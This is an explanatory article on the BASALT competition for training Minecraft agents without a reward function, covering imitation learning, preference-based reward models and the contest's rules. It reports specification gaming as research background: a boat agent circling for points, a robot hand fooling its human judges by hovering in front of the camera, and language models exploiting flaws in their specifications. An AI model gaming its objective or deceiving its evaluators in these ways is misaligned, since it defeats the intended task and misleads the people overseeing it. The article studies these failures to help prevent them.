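# The BASALT competition on Minecraft tasks without a reward function

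## Reward functions, learning from people, and Minecraft

An agent (a program that controls a player in the video game Minecraft) starts in the mountains with two buckets of water, a stone pickaxe, a stone shovel and 20 blocks of cobblestone. According to the task page, AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall*, the agent should build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent takes the picture by facing the waterfall and throwing a snowball, which also ends the attempt. The English description is for the people who build the agent and those who judge it. No code checks whether the waterfall exists or is beautiful, and the agent never receives a score.

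The task comes from BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, a competition that ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. Rohin Shah led the first edition with colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Their co-organisers came from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Eastern Finland and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) set out the design before the July 2021 launch. It has four tasks: find a cave, make the waterfall, pen up animals in a village, and build a village house. Entrants could train their agents however they liked, and people then compared videos of the results. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) looks back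 on the second edition. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues) describes the standing benchmark that the organisers later made from the material.

### What an agent in Minecraft sees and does

Minecraft has no set goal. Its world is made of blocks that players can dig up, carry and place, and people play it to farm, build castles, explore or fight. BASALT agents play through MineRL, a software package that sends the agent images from the game and sends the agent's actions back, 20 times a second.

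MineRL's *General Information* documents the 2021 version. At each step, the agent received a first-person colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, a count of the items it carried and the name of the item in its hand. It then set several on/off switches: forward, back, left, right, jump, sneak, sprint, attack, and "use", which applies whatever the agent is holding. It also chose two angles for turning the camera and could switch to a different item. To pour water, the agent had to walk to a place where the water could fall, select the bucket, look at a suitable block and press "use".

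For the 2022 contest, the developers made the interface more like a human player's. MineRL's release notes list a 640 by 360 pixel image, no item counts by default, and mouse control of the game's menus. The Escape key replaced the snowball as the way to end a task. This version caps the waterfall task at 6,000 steps, or five minutes of play, so an agent may make several thousand small decisions to carry out a one-sentence request.

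Minecraft generates each landscape from a seed, a number that fixes where the hills, rivers and villages go. The organisers tested agents on different seeds from those used in training, so memorising a route to a good cliff would not have helped an agent.

### Reward functions and specification gaming

A policy is the mapping from what an agent has observed to the action it takes next. In a typical BASALT entry, much of the policy was a neural network that took in an image and output switches and camera angles. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an attempt. The reward function is the rule, usually a piece of code, that produces these numbers. BASALT's sister contest, MineRL Diamond, had a reward function that gave an agent 1 point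 for its first log, 2 for its first planks, and so on through better tools to 1,024 for a diamond. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) records that no team obtained a diamond in the 2019 round, but the points still measured how far each agent had got.

Code can check for a diamond by looking at the inventory. A reward for a waterfall could count the blocks of flowing water in view, but an agent could then collect the reward by standing in front of a natural waterfall, and the count doesn't measure whether the picture is any good.

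In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for the general problem of behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. Their collection had about 60 cases by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

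The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course and are not directly rewarded for progress towards the finish. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent to maximise the score, which they had assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to knock them over as they came back. While doing this, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

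The learning algorithm had worked as intended. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, and add that better algorithms can make the problem worse, since a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that training mistakenly treats the reward function as the definition of the best behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wants.

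Progress since then has not removed the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of frontier language models in eight environments. All the models exploited flaws in their specifications, and reinforcement learning on reasoning made them do so substantially more often.

Clark and Amodei suggested that agents could learn from people instead. An agent that imitated human players would head for the finish, because nearly all humans do. A little human evaluation might have stopped the circling.

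### Learning from demonstrations

The BASALT organisers use "learning from human feedback" broadly, to mean training on any information that people give about what they want. One kind of such information is a demonstration, which is a recording of the screen images, key presses and mouse movements of a person doing the task. According to AIcrowd's contest page, the organisers supplied 40 to 80 demonstrations per task.

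Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use the demonstrations, treats them as a supervised learning problem. The network is given an image from a demonstration and predicts what the player did at that moment, and the training algorithm corrects the prediction towards the player's real action. Training uses no reward and does not require running the game. The organisers gave all entrants a baseline agent of this type. It used only the current image and had no memory, so it could not tell whether it had made a waterfall that it saw.

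On the waterfall task, this baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely created one. Shah and colleagues suspected that pouring water was too small a fraction of the recorded actions. Suppose a demonstration lasts 6,000 steps and the player pours water on three of them. A policy that never pours would be wrong about pouring on only those three steps. That is a tiny error by the measure used in training, but the policy would never create a waterfall.

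A second weakness is that errors compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. A cloned policy learns from the situations the demonstrator encountered. When it acts on its own, its mistakes take it into situations that no demonstration covers, such as the bottom of a pit the demonstrator walked around. It has little training data for these situations, so it errs again.

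Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visits, and the task lasts T steps. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and up to T more can follow it, so the expected total can be as high as T²ε in the worst case. With T = 6,000 and ε = 1/10,000, this bound is 3,600 mistakes per attempt, compared with 0.6 for a policy that stayed in familiar situations. In most tasks the total is lower, because a player who takes a wrong step can often walk back, but in some problems the errors do grow with the square of T.

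Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learned policy acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken, and the algorithm retrains the policy on the old and new data together, then repeats the process. This requires an expert to be available throughout training. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that robotics researchers still treat DAgger as a standard method.

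Later theory suggests that the severity of the problem depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises results in which the problem looks milder with discrete actions, and changing the training loss alone may remove the penalty for long tasks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot's joints, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Minecraft has discrete keys and continuous camera angles, but the BASALT baseline converted the camera movements into discrete turns.

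Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the same recordings to infer a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would score well, then trains a policy to maximise that function. The agent can practise in the game with this reward, so it can also learn what to do in places where the demonstrator never went.

### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations require a person who can do the task, but recognising a good performance is often easier than giving one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this difference in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their program showed a person two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, rated the two equally good, or said they were unable to compare them. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts human judgments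 and whose output serves as the reward.

The link between a reward and a judgment is a formula. Let R1 and R2 be the total rewards that the model assigns to clips 1 and 2. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(βR1) / (exp(βR1) + exp(βR2))

where β stands for how reliably the person picks the clip with the higher reward. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the better clip wins almost every time. Suppose that β = 1, R1 = 3 and R2 = 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, so clip 1 should win with probability 20.1 / 22.8, or 88 percent. Adding 10 to both rewards would change nothing, because only the difference counts.

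Training runs the formula backwards. The judgments are known, the rewards are not, and the algorithm adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities fit the choices that people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example the penalty is about 0.13 if the person prefers clip 1 and about 2.13 if the person prefers clip 2, so a surprising judgment pulls much harder on the network than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues, who in effect set β to 1, compare the scheme to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. (BASALT's organisers used a different rating system, TrueSkill, to score the agents themselves.)

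The full method runs three processes at once. The policy acts and learns from the reward model's current output, people compare clips of the policy's current behaviour, and the reward model updates on their answers. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for this behaviour. On a set of standard simulated-robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more uneven. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent still failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Short clips could also be a problem for a task like the waterfall, where two seconds of an agent walking uphill give a judge very little information.

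An agent can game a reward model too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the model captured only part of what mattered. One agent playing Pong, a video version of table tennis, learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. New comparisons during training correct such errors because the judges see the odd behaviour and rate it lower. They help less when the behaviour fools the judges. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand from the same research that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the person watching thought it was grasping the object. More comparisons from the same camera position would have repeated the mistake.

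## July 2021: the case for testing on tasks without a reward function

By 2021 researchers had many methods for learning from people but no standard way to compare them. Rohin Shah said in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL that people would make up a new environment to test each new method. He wanted a benchmark, a fixed test that different research groups could share, and he wanted it to reflect the situation of someone building an AI system for a real-world job. That person has an idea of the job and can usually describe it, but doesn't have a reward function for it.

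In their *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) start their argument for the benchmark from the point that a reward function is only flawed evidence of what its designer wants. Designers can therefore add to it or do without it. Other evidence includes demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the state in which people have left their surroundings. For example, an intact fragile vase suggests that the people in the house don't want it broken.

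These other kinds of evidence are also easier to give. A reward function has to be right in every situation that could come up, whereas someone giving feedback only has to say what the agent should do, or which of two attempts went better, in the situations they see.

The people who most need these methods have no reward function, so a realistic test should put researchers in the same position. The test must not provide a reward function for training the agent, choosing the settings, or judging how well the agent did.

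### What goes wrong when researchers only hide the reward

According to VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning*, a typical study at the time took an existing reinforcement learning benchmark, removed the rewards, trained an agent on some form of human feedback, and then scored the agent with the original reward function. Common choices were Atari games and simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. This procedure takes little effort and produces a numerical score. But the designers of these benchmarks wanted them to be hard for reinforcement learning, and had no particular reason to make the goal hard to guess. If an agent can guess the goal from the environment alone, a high score is weak evidence that it learned anything from the human feedback.

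In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and loses a life by missing the ball. An agent that had learned only "don't die" would keep returning the ball, and so would still break the bricks.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games without using the game score at all. They rewarded the agents for surprise. One network, φ, compresses each screen image x into a short list of numbers, and another network, f, predicts the compressed version of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action a. The reward at time t is the squared error of that prediction:

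r = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

An agent that maximises this reward looks for situations it cannot yet predict. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the agent hits more of them, so hitting bricks earns it reward. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learns to stay alive. One version of the curious agent, which was never told the goal of any game, collected more game points than an agent acting at random in 75 percent of the games. In some games, the scores came close to those of agents trained on the score itself.

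In the proposal, Shah and colleagues say that curious agents tend to get high reward in Atari, which somewhat overstates this result. An agent can beat random play without getting a high score, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues also found that many Atari environments can reveal the true reward more directly, through a signal to the learning algorithm that an attempt has ended, so they removed this signal. With the signal left in, a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays alive is enough for a high score in Breakout.

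The evidence from MuJoCo concerns Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forwards, and a method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a network, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's. The discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for steps that look like the demonstrator's. In a common version, the agent's reward for a step is −log(1 − D), which increases with D.

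If the discriminator is uninformative and outputs 1/2 for every step, the reward is always log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the agent does. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, in which this constant reward produced a score of 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of what an expert gets. An attempt ends when the robot falls, so an agent that receives 0.69 per step learns to stay up. Hopper's real reward function also rewards staying up, so, as Shah noted in his Alignment Newsletter, a policy that stands still gets 1,000 points even though the task is to hop.

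The problem persists after the discriminator has learned something. The formula never gives a negative number, so it favours long attempts over short ones. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a toy world that has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The demonstrator walks from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal. The agent walks to the midpoint, goes back to the start, returns to the midpoint and then goes to the goal. The move from start to midpoint makes up half of the steps in both recordings, so a fully trained discriminator gives it D = 1/2 and a reward of 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the agent's, which gives D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The step back earns roughly nothing, since the demonstrator never takes it. With a standard discount of 1 percent per step of delay, the direct route is worth about 1.8 and the detour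 about 2.4, so the agent gets more reward from the detour than from imitating the demonstrator.

Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that if an agent does well with a reward that is always positive, it is hard to attribute the result to what the discriminator learned, because any such reward is often enough to solve the task. A reward that is always negative has the opposite bias and pushes agents to end the attempt. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments in which agents with positive rewards ran into the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Agents with negative rewards did better when they could end an attempt only by completing the task. When an attempt could end in other ways, they ended it quickly and succeeded less often.

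In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) found both biases in a single algorithm, GAIL. They built two tiny tasks, one that adds a point for every step, which favors long attempts, and one that subtracts a point for every step, which favors short ones. Two published implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first task but did worse than random on the second. Another implementation failed on the first and succeeded on the second. A researcher who tested on only one of the tasks could therefore have ranked GAIL near the top or near the bottom, depending on the implementation.

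Results can also be misleading if researchers use the hidden reward to tune their methods. Every learning method has settings, such as network size or learning speed, and researchers usually try many combinations and keep the best. If they choose by the hidden reward, they use information that a designer would not have on a real task. Shah compared this with research on language models, where researchers had overestimated the models' ability to learn from a few examples because they had tuned the prompts on many more.

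The demonstrations in such studies are often unrealistic as well. They may come from an agent that another researcher trained on the true reward, since this is easier than recording people. In the same newsletter, Shah summarises work by Orsini, Raichuk, Hussenot and colleagues, who found that the best training loss differs between these synthetic demonstrations and human ones. People stop to think, for instance, so the same image may be paired with the right action in one recording and with no action in another. BASALT has no rule against synthetic demonstrations but mostly avoids them, because it is difficult to train an agent to produce them without a reward.

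### The opposite remedy

Freire and colleagues, who included the BASALT organiser Stuart Russell, instead concluded from similar evidence that realistic benchmarks are slow and unreliable, and cannot show which part of a method failed. They proposed a set of very small tasks that each test one ability, much as programmers test individual functions before a whole program. In one task, the agent has to make ten correct choices in a row to earn any reward. Learning from comparisons did worse on this task than learning from demonstrations, probably because the agent had to find the right path by chance before anyone could prefer it. The researchers could then test several fixes and see which helped.

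This works because the small tasks have known reward functions, so a computer can score thousands of attempts. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues), a benchmark for learning from preferences, also treats quick evaluation of candidate algorithms as a key requirement. Two more BASALT organisers, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, co-wrote the paper.

BASALT gave up this speed. In their retrospective on the first year, Shah and colleagues list the missing reward among the likely reasons for low participation, because teams could not tell whether a change to their agent was an improvement. The organisers had partly anticipated this. Their proposal suggested that teams debug their code on MineRL's tree-chopping task, which has a reward function, and simulate the human comparisons in code with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used. Using a hidden reward to find bugs is reasonable. The objection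 is to using it for the final score and to letting that score guide researchers' choices.

### Two criteria for a task

In the newsletter, Shah reduces the requirements to two. A reward function for the task should be hard to write, and the environment should allow an agent to pursue many other goals.

The demand for many possible goals is a response to benchmarks such as Breakout and Hopper, where the goal is easy to guess from the environment. In Pong, for example, a player either hits the ball back or loses the point. In Minecraft, an agent on a mountainside with two buckets of water could dig a tunnel, start a farm or look for sheep, and nothing around it suggests making a waterfall. Staying alive for five minutes would accomplish none of the task. Curiosity might lead it to interesting places but would give it no reason to pour water at a good spot and then step back for the picture,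 so information about the goal has to come from people.

The organisers had to rely on people for scoring because the tasks needed rewards that are hard to write. If a program could reliably score a video, an entrant could use its score as a reward during training, and the task would have a reward function after all. Shah and colleagues call human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" in the proposal, because nearly any other measure would need a formal specification of the task.

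An automatic score would not necessarily be a usable reward. For example, a count of flowing water blocks might rank honest attempts fairly well, even though an agent trained on it could game it. A benchmark could therefore use an imperfect automatic score if nobody trained or tuned against it, but this is hard to guarantee in a contest with prizes.

A reader of the newsletter commented that if the tasks were split into parts, a program could score some parts, such as finding water, and leave people to judge only the beauty of the waterfall. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft but said it would defeat the purpose of having tasks where no one can automate the reward. He conceded that the organisers could have computed scores from the game's internal data without giving entrants a reward function, because the rules barred entrants from reading that data. He said they had considered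 such tasks but had not thought of any they liked as much.

The same reader wondered whether one could fix Pong instead, for example by making losing the goal. Shah thought such changes could easily improve on the standard benchmarks, but he expected the results to be unrealistic in some other way.

### Hard to define, or hard to compute from an image

In the retrospective, Shah and colleagues describe the tasks as involving "high-level concepts that cannot be easily identified programmatically". Such concepts can be hard to identify for two separate reasons. Nobody can write down what makes a waterfall beautiful, even with complete knowledge of the scene. Being inside a cave is much easier to define, but it is hard to check from the image on the screen, which is all the agent and its designer have. Minecraft stores the type and position of every block, and a program with access to that data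 could check whether the player is standing in a natural hollow under the ground, apart from borderline cases such as a deep overhang.

Shah said on TalkRL that he would have no idea how to start writing a program that detects a waterfall in a rectangle of pixels, but that machine learning can pick up the concept from examples. A waterfall is hard to detect in an image, and its beauty is hard to define. The four tasks differ in how much of each difficulty they present.

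| Task | What a program could check with the game's internal data | What still needs a person's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Whether the player is inside a natural cave | Little, apart from borderline cases |
| Make a waterfall | Whether the agent poured water and the water falls | Whether the waterfall and the picture are beautiful |
| Pen up animals in a village | Whether two animals of the same kind are inside a closed pen next to a house | What counts as harm to the village |
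| Build a village house | Which existing blocks the agent removed | Whether the result is a house, and whether it matches the village's style |

The cave task and most of the animal pen task are hard to specify only because entrants could not use the game's data. Shah and colleagues defend that restriction in the proposal, arguing that designers in the real world usually have no perfect simulator to consult. A household robot, for example, has to work out from its cameras whether a cup is on the table. The defence is sound, but the restriction makes these tasks partly a test of image recognition. With enough labelled pictures, a network can learn to recognise caves, and a few lines of code can turn its output into a reward.

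Better image recognition helps less with beauty and style. A network could learn to predict which waterfalls people find beautiful, but only from people's judgments, which would make it a reward model of the kind described above. The interviewer on TalkRL asked about even harder goals, such as irony. Shah thought that a large language model might learn the concept from text on the internet, and that designers could then use the model in a reward. On this view, a task can become easier to specify as models improve, without anyone writing a definition. Researchers who later tested agents on the BASALT tasks scored parts of the tasks by objective criteria.

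### Whether handwritten rules would be enough

CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021), a 9 July notice from the Berkeley centre, describes tasks whose goal people must communicate through demonstrations, preferences or some other form of feedback. But the rules also let entrants write a reward function by hand, if they thought they could, or script the agent's behaviour without using learning.

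Letting participants write reward functions drew the main objection when Shah announced the competition online. One commenter said this made the contest less interesting, and would have preferred that designers not know the task in advance, so that the agent had to learn it entirely from demonstrations or a description. Shah replied that real-world designers do know the task in advance, and that he did not want to ban anything they could use in practice. He also saw the permission as a way to test the claim, made by people who work on AI safety, that reward functions are hard to write. If they are right, it should be possible to find tasks where everyone is free to write one and nobody succeeds.

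He was less sure about scripted behaviour. He conceded that these four tasks might be simple enough for a script, even if most tasks in the world are not. But he predicted that scripts would also fall short, unless someone put more work into them than it would take to build a system that learns from demonstrations. The organisers had thought about how they would solve each candidate task by hand and had dropped a couple that seemed too easy to script. On TalkRL he said they had spent a lot of time making sure ordinary programming could not trivially solve the tasks.

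The commenter was not fully persuaded. They could imagine making the waterfall without any machine learning, though with a lot of work, and suspected that such a solution would not carry over to harder tasks. They would not have minded the permissive rules if the task had been to follow arbitrary instructions in English, since nobody can write a script for every instruction. Shah granted that the commenter might be right.

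The prediction is hard to refute because it makes an exception for great effort, and a team that won with scripts might have worked very hard on them. One could still compare the hours it takes to build a scripted agent with the hours it takes to build a learned agent of the same quality. The objection is also weaker for the benchmark, which Shah hoped would outlast the contest. A team that wants a prize will use whatever works, and the winning team of 2021 did script part of its agent. But a script that makes waterfalls is no use to a researcher who wants to publish a paper on learning from people, and Shah thought a paper based on such a script would embarrass its author.

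### What the organisers hoped to gain

Shah and colleagues give three reasons in the proposal for wanting better methods of learning from people. The most immediate is that such methods would let AI systems do fuzzy tasks, which people can describe and judge but cannot easily turn into a reward function. Summarising an article is one such task, because what belongs in a good summary depends on the article. Researchers had already trained a model to summarise well by having it imitate human summaries and learn from comparisons between summaries.

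They give the example of a future virtual assistant. Alice asks it to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would point this out and ask whether she was sure, or might even refuse. No one can list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hesitate. With human feedback, designers could train the assistant to check with Alice whenever a person in its place would.

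They also hoped to make AI easier to govern. A law cannot simply require an AI system to be fair or safe, because nobody knows how to define these words precisely enough. It could require developers to train the system to match what a reasonable person would understand by them. The proposal applies this to recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see online. Critics blame these systems for political polarisation and the spread of extremist content, and companies have tried, without clear success, to make them serve users' wellbeing. A company could instead train its system to promote whatever people predict would be good for the user, and legislators could require this.

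The organisers acknowledge that other researchers dispute that recommender systems do this harm. They also note that people disagree about what is good for a user, and that training on human feedback cannot resolve this disagreement because it can only match some particular person's predictions. They would not be surprised if someone found a different solution to this particular problem.

Shah was even more doubtful on TalkRL, where he discussed the cost of computation. He guessed that an ordinary recommender might use a million arithmetic operations on a post. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, needed several hundred billion for each word, so it would need perhaps ten million times as much computation for a whole post. He did not think human feedback was obviously the right choice for recommenders at that point, though he expected it to become so as costs fell. He still saw a use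 for research showing that it was feasible. He said regulators often don't know what to demand because no one has offered them an alternative to what companies already do.

The most ambitious hope concerned value alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue people's goals instead of mistaken versions of them. Some researchers, including Russell, argue that a sufficiently powerful agent with a wrongly specified objective could cause an existential catastrophe. Shah and colleagues call learning from human feedback a natural approach to alignment, though Shah said in the online discussion that better methods would help but not solve the problem. The proposal also mentions possible misuse, since the feedback that trains a language model to write good summaries could also train it to write hate speech. The organisers expected some harm of this kind, but more benefit than harm.

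Another commenter questioned whether four Minecraft tasks had any bearing on a danger of that size, since writing a reward function for one specific task seemed very different from writing one for a general AI system. Safety also requires a higher standard, because a powerful system could exploit the one case in a thousand where its reward function is wrong. A contest that ranks agents by how well they usually build waterfalls would not detect such a case.

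Shah replied that he believed the claim for specific tasks too, whatever others in the field thought. If separate narrow systems could do every task, and only general systems were dangerous, he would campaign for building only narrow ones. Others in the thread doubted that this choice would be available. One gave the example of the seemingly narrow task of answering customers' questions for Amazon. A customer may ask about a broken page, and a system that could read the code and find the fault would give a better answer, so a company has a commercial reason to make its narrow system more general.

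## The four tasks and the rules of the first competition

The first contest opened on 7 July 2021 and accepted entries until 15 October. Teams submitted a separate agent for each of the four tasks, and all four counted towards the final score. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues hoped this would encourage general methods, because a team that hard-coded its solution would have to start again for every task.

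| Task | Starting place | Items supplied in 2021, besides a snowball | Time limit in the 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave (FindCave) | Plains | None | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall (MakeWaterfall) | Mountains | 2 buckets of water, stone pickaxe, stone shovel, 20 cobblestone | 5 minutes |
| Pen up animals (CreateVillageAnimalPen) | A village on the plains | 64 fence posts, 64 fence gates, a carrot, wheat, seeds | 5 minutes |
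| Build a house (BuildVillageHouse) | A village in a random type of landscape | Stone pickaxe, stone axe, a large stock of building materials | 12 minutes |

The time limits come from MineRL's documentation of the 2022 tasks, since the 2021 documentation gives no figures. AIcrowd (2021) warned entrants that some demonstrations lasted longer than an agent would be allowed to play, so the 2021 agents also had a limit.

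In all four tasks, an agent ended its attempt by throwing a snowball, so it had to recognise when it had finished. This was the main challenge of the cave task, in which the agent explored until it found a cave that the game had generated and threw the snowball once inside. An agent that mistook a shadow under a tree for a cave would end its attempt too early. The 2022 wording also forbade digging down from the surface. The organisers meant the cave task to be the easiest and the house-building task to be the hardest.

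The judges were to consider whether the agent had made a waterfall and how good the picture looked. The pickaxe, shovel and cobblestone help the agent get around in steep terrain. A player with two buckets can produce an endless supply of water. MineRL's own list for 2021 has only one bucket, but this makes little practical difference because one is enough for a large waterfall.

The house has to be new, in the style of the village and in a suitable place, such as beside the village path. AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* also tells the agent not to harm the village and to finish with a short tour, turning slowly to show all the walls and the roof. The tour is needed because the judges see only what the agent sees. Houses on the plains use oak, while those in the desert use sandstone, so the agent has to look at the neighbouring houses to know which materials to use. It starts with 64 pieces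 each of 23 materials, including three kinds of wood, two kinds of sandstone, and ready-made doors and stairs, because the 2021 interface for these tasks had no action for crafting.

### Penning up two animals

In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, the winning team of 2021, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), use the animal pen to explain why most of the tasks need memory and long-range planning. The agent begins in a village and has to find flat ground next to a house. It may have to reshape the ground before building, according to AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen*. It then places fence posts in a closed ring and adds a gate. A ring around a space of three by three blocks takes 16 pieces, and a gap can let the animals out.

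Next, the agent leaves to look for two chickens, two cows, two pigs or two sheep. In a 64 by 64 image, a sheep 20 blocks away covers only a few pixels. Cows and sheep follow a player who holds wheat, pigs follow carrots, and chickens follow seeds. The agent therefore has to select the right food, walk back without losing the animals, lead them through the gate, get out and shut the gate before they follow. Finally, it steps back, turns to face the pen and throws the snowball.

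The agent must do all this without harming the village. AIcrowd's examples of harm include taking animals from an existing pen (an obvious shortcut), damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers.

The current image often isn't enough to decide what to do next. An agent that meets two cows in a meadow should lead them to its pen if it has already built one, and otherwise should build one. The item counts help, since an agent with fewer than 64 fence posts has probably started building. But they don't show where the pen is. The interface provides no map or coordinates, and the pen may be hidden behind a row of houses. An agent that comes across a fence with animals behind it also has to know whether it built the fence. If so, the task may be nearly finished; otherwise, it should leave the animals alone.

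Early decisions also affect later ones. If the agent builds far from any animals, it may run out of time on the walk back, but nothing looks wrong while it is placing the fence. Goecks and colleagues describe this kind of long-term reasoning as one of the main difficulties for methods that learn a whole task from data.

### The demonstrations and the baseline

The organisers provided 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, a small dataset by machine learning standards. Eighty five-minute recordings would total less than seven hours of play. Goecks and colleagues note that some players did not complete the task. Entrants could ignore the recordings and collect other kinds of feedback, though Shah and colleagues expected the winners to use the recordings.

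The behavioural cloning baseline trained in a couple of hours on the recordings for one task, and teams could submit it unchanged. It used discrete camera turns, which put camera errors and key-press errors on a similar scale during training.

This agent seldom made a waterfall, probably because pouring is rare in the recordings. Even at a good cliff edge, most recorded steps show the player walking or looking around. If a player poured water on one in every 50 steps spent in such places, the best guess for any single step would be that the player will not pour. A policy that always took the most probable action would never pour, and one that sampled actions from the predicted probabilities would pour only occasionally. It would also need to have selected the bucket first, which is another rare action. Shah and colleagues presume that the baseline went to waterfalls to photograph them. If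 so, it had learned the final step of the demonstrations, taking a picture, but not the earlier step of making the waterfall.

AIcrowd's list of untried improvements begins with information that the baseline ignored, such as the item counts. Pouring water turns a full bucket into an empty one, so an agent that sees a waterfall while it still has two full buckets can conclude that it probably didn't make the waterfall. The list also includes memory, comparisons between the agent's own attempts, and corrections. To give a correction, a person watches an attempt, finds a moment when the agent stood in a good spot, and tells it that it should have made a waterfall there. Corrections directly address the rarity of pouring, because the person can pick out the few moments that matter, whereas behavioural cloning weights every step of a recording equally.

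AIcrowd thought that letting a person switch between types of feedback might work much better than using any one type alone. Demonstrations would get the agent started, comparisons would improve it in general, and corrections would fix particular faults. AIcrowd advised teams not to attempt the full combination, which was probably far too ambitious for the contest.

By default, the images an agent saw in training differed slightly from those in the final test. During training, the game drew them directly at 64 by 64 pixels. For the final test, it drew them at a higher resolution, so that the judges could see what was happening, and then shrank them for the agent. The two kinds of small image look identical to a person, but neural networks can be very sensitive to such differences. The organisers guessed that it would not matter much. Teams could avoid the mismatch by training on the shrunken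 images, but training would then take two to three times as long.

### What teams could and could not use

Shah and colleagues call their approach "no-holds-barred". Teams could use any method, as designers of real systems can, except that they could not take information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the interface gave the agent. AIcrowd's examples of forbidden information are the distance to the nearest tree and a list of all blocks around the agent.

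The ban covered training as well as the final test. A team could not, for instance, read from the simulator whether the agent was in a village and use that as a reward, even if the finished agent saw only images. One commenter on *BASALT a benchmark for learning from human feedback* asked whether a team could use the game engine to generate many pictures of trees, train a network to recognise them, and build that network into its agent. Rohin Shah answered that the rules forbade this too. A team that wanted a tree detector could instead have people label ordinary screen images, which counted as human feedback.

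Shah added that the contest banned pretrained models that had not been public before it started. Without this rule, a team could do most of its training in advance, with as much computation or simulator data as it liked, and submit only a short final stage for inspection. AIcrowd described a stricter check, in which the organisers would delete all files larger than 30 MB from a team's code to make sure that it contained no pretrained models or large datasets. Presumably a team's code could still download a public model.

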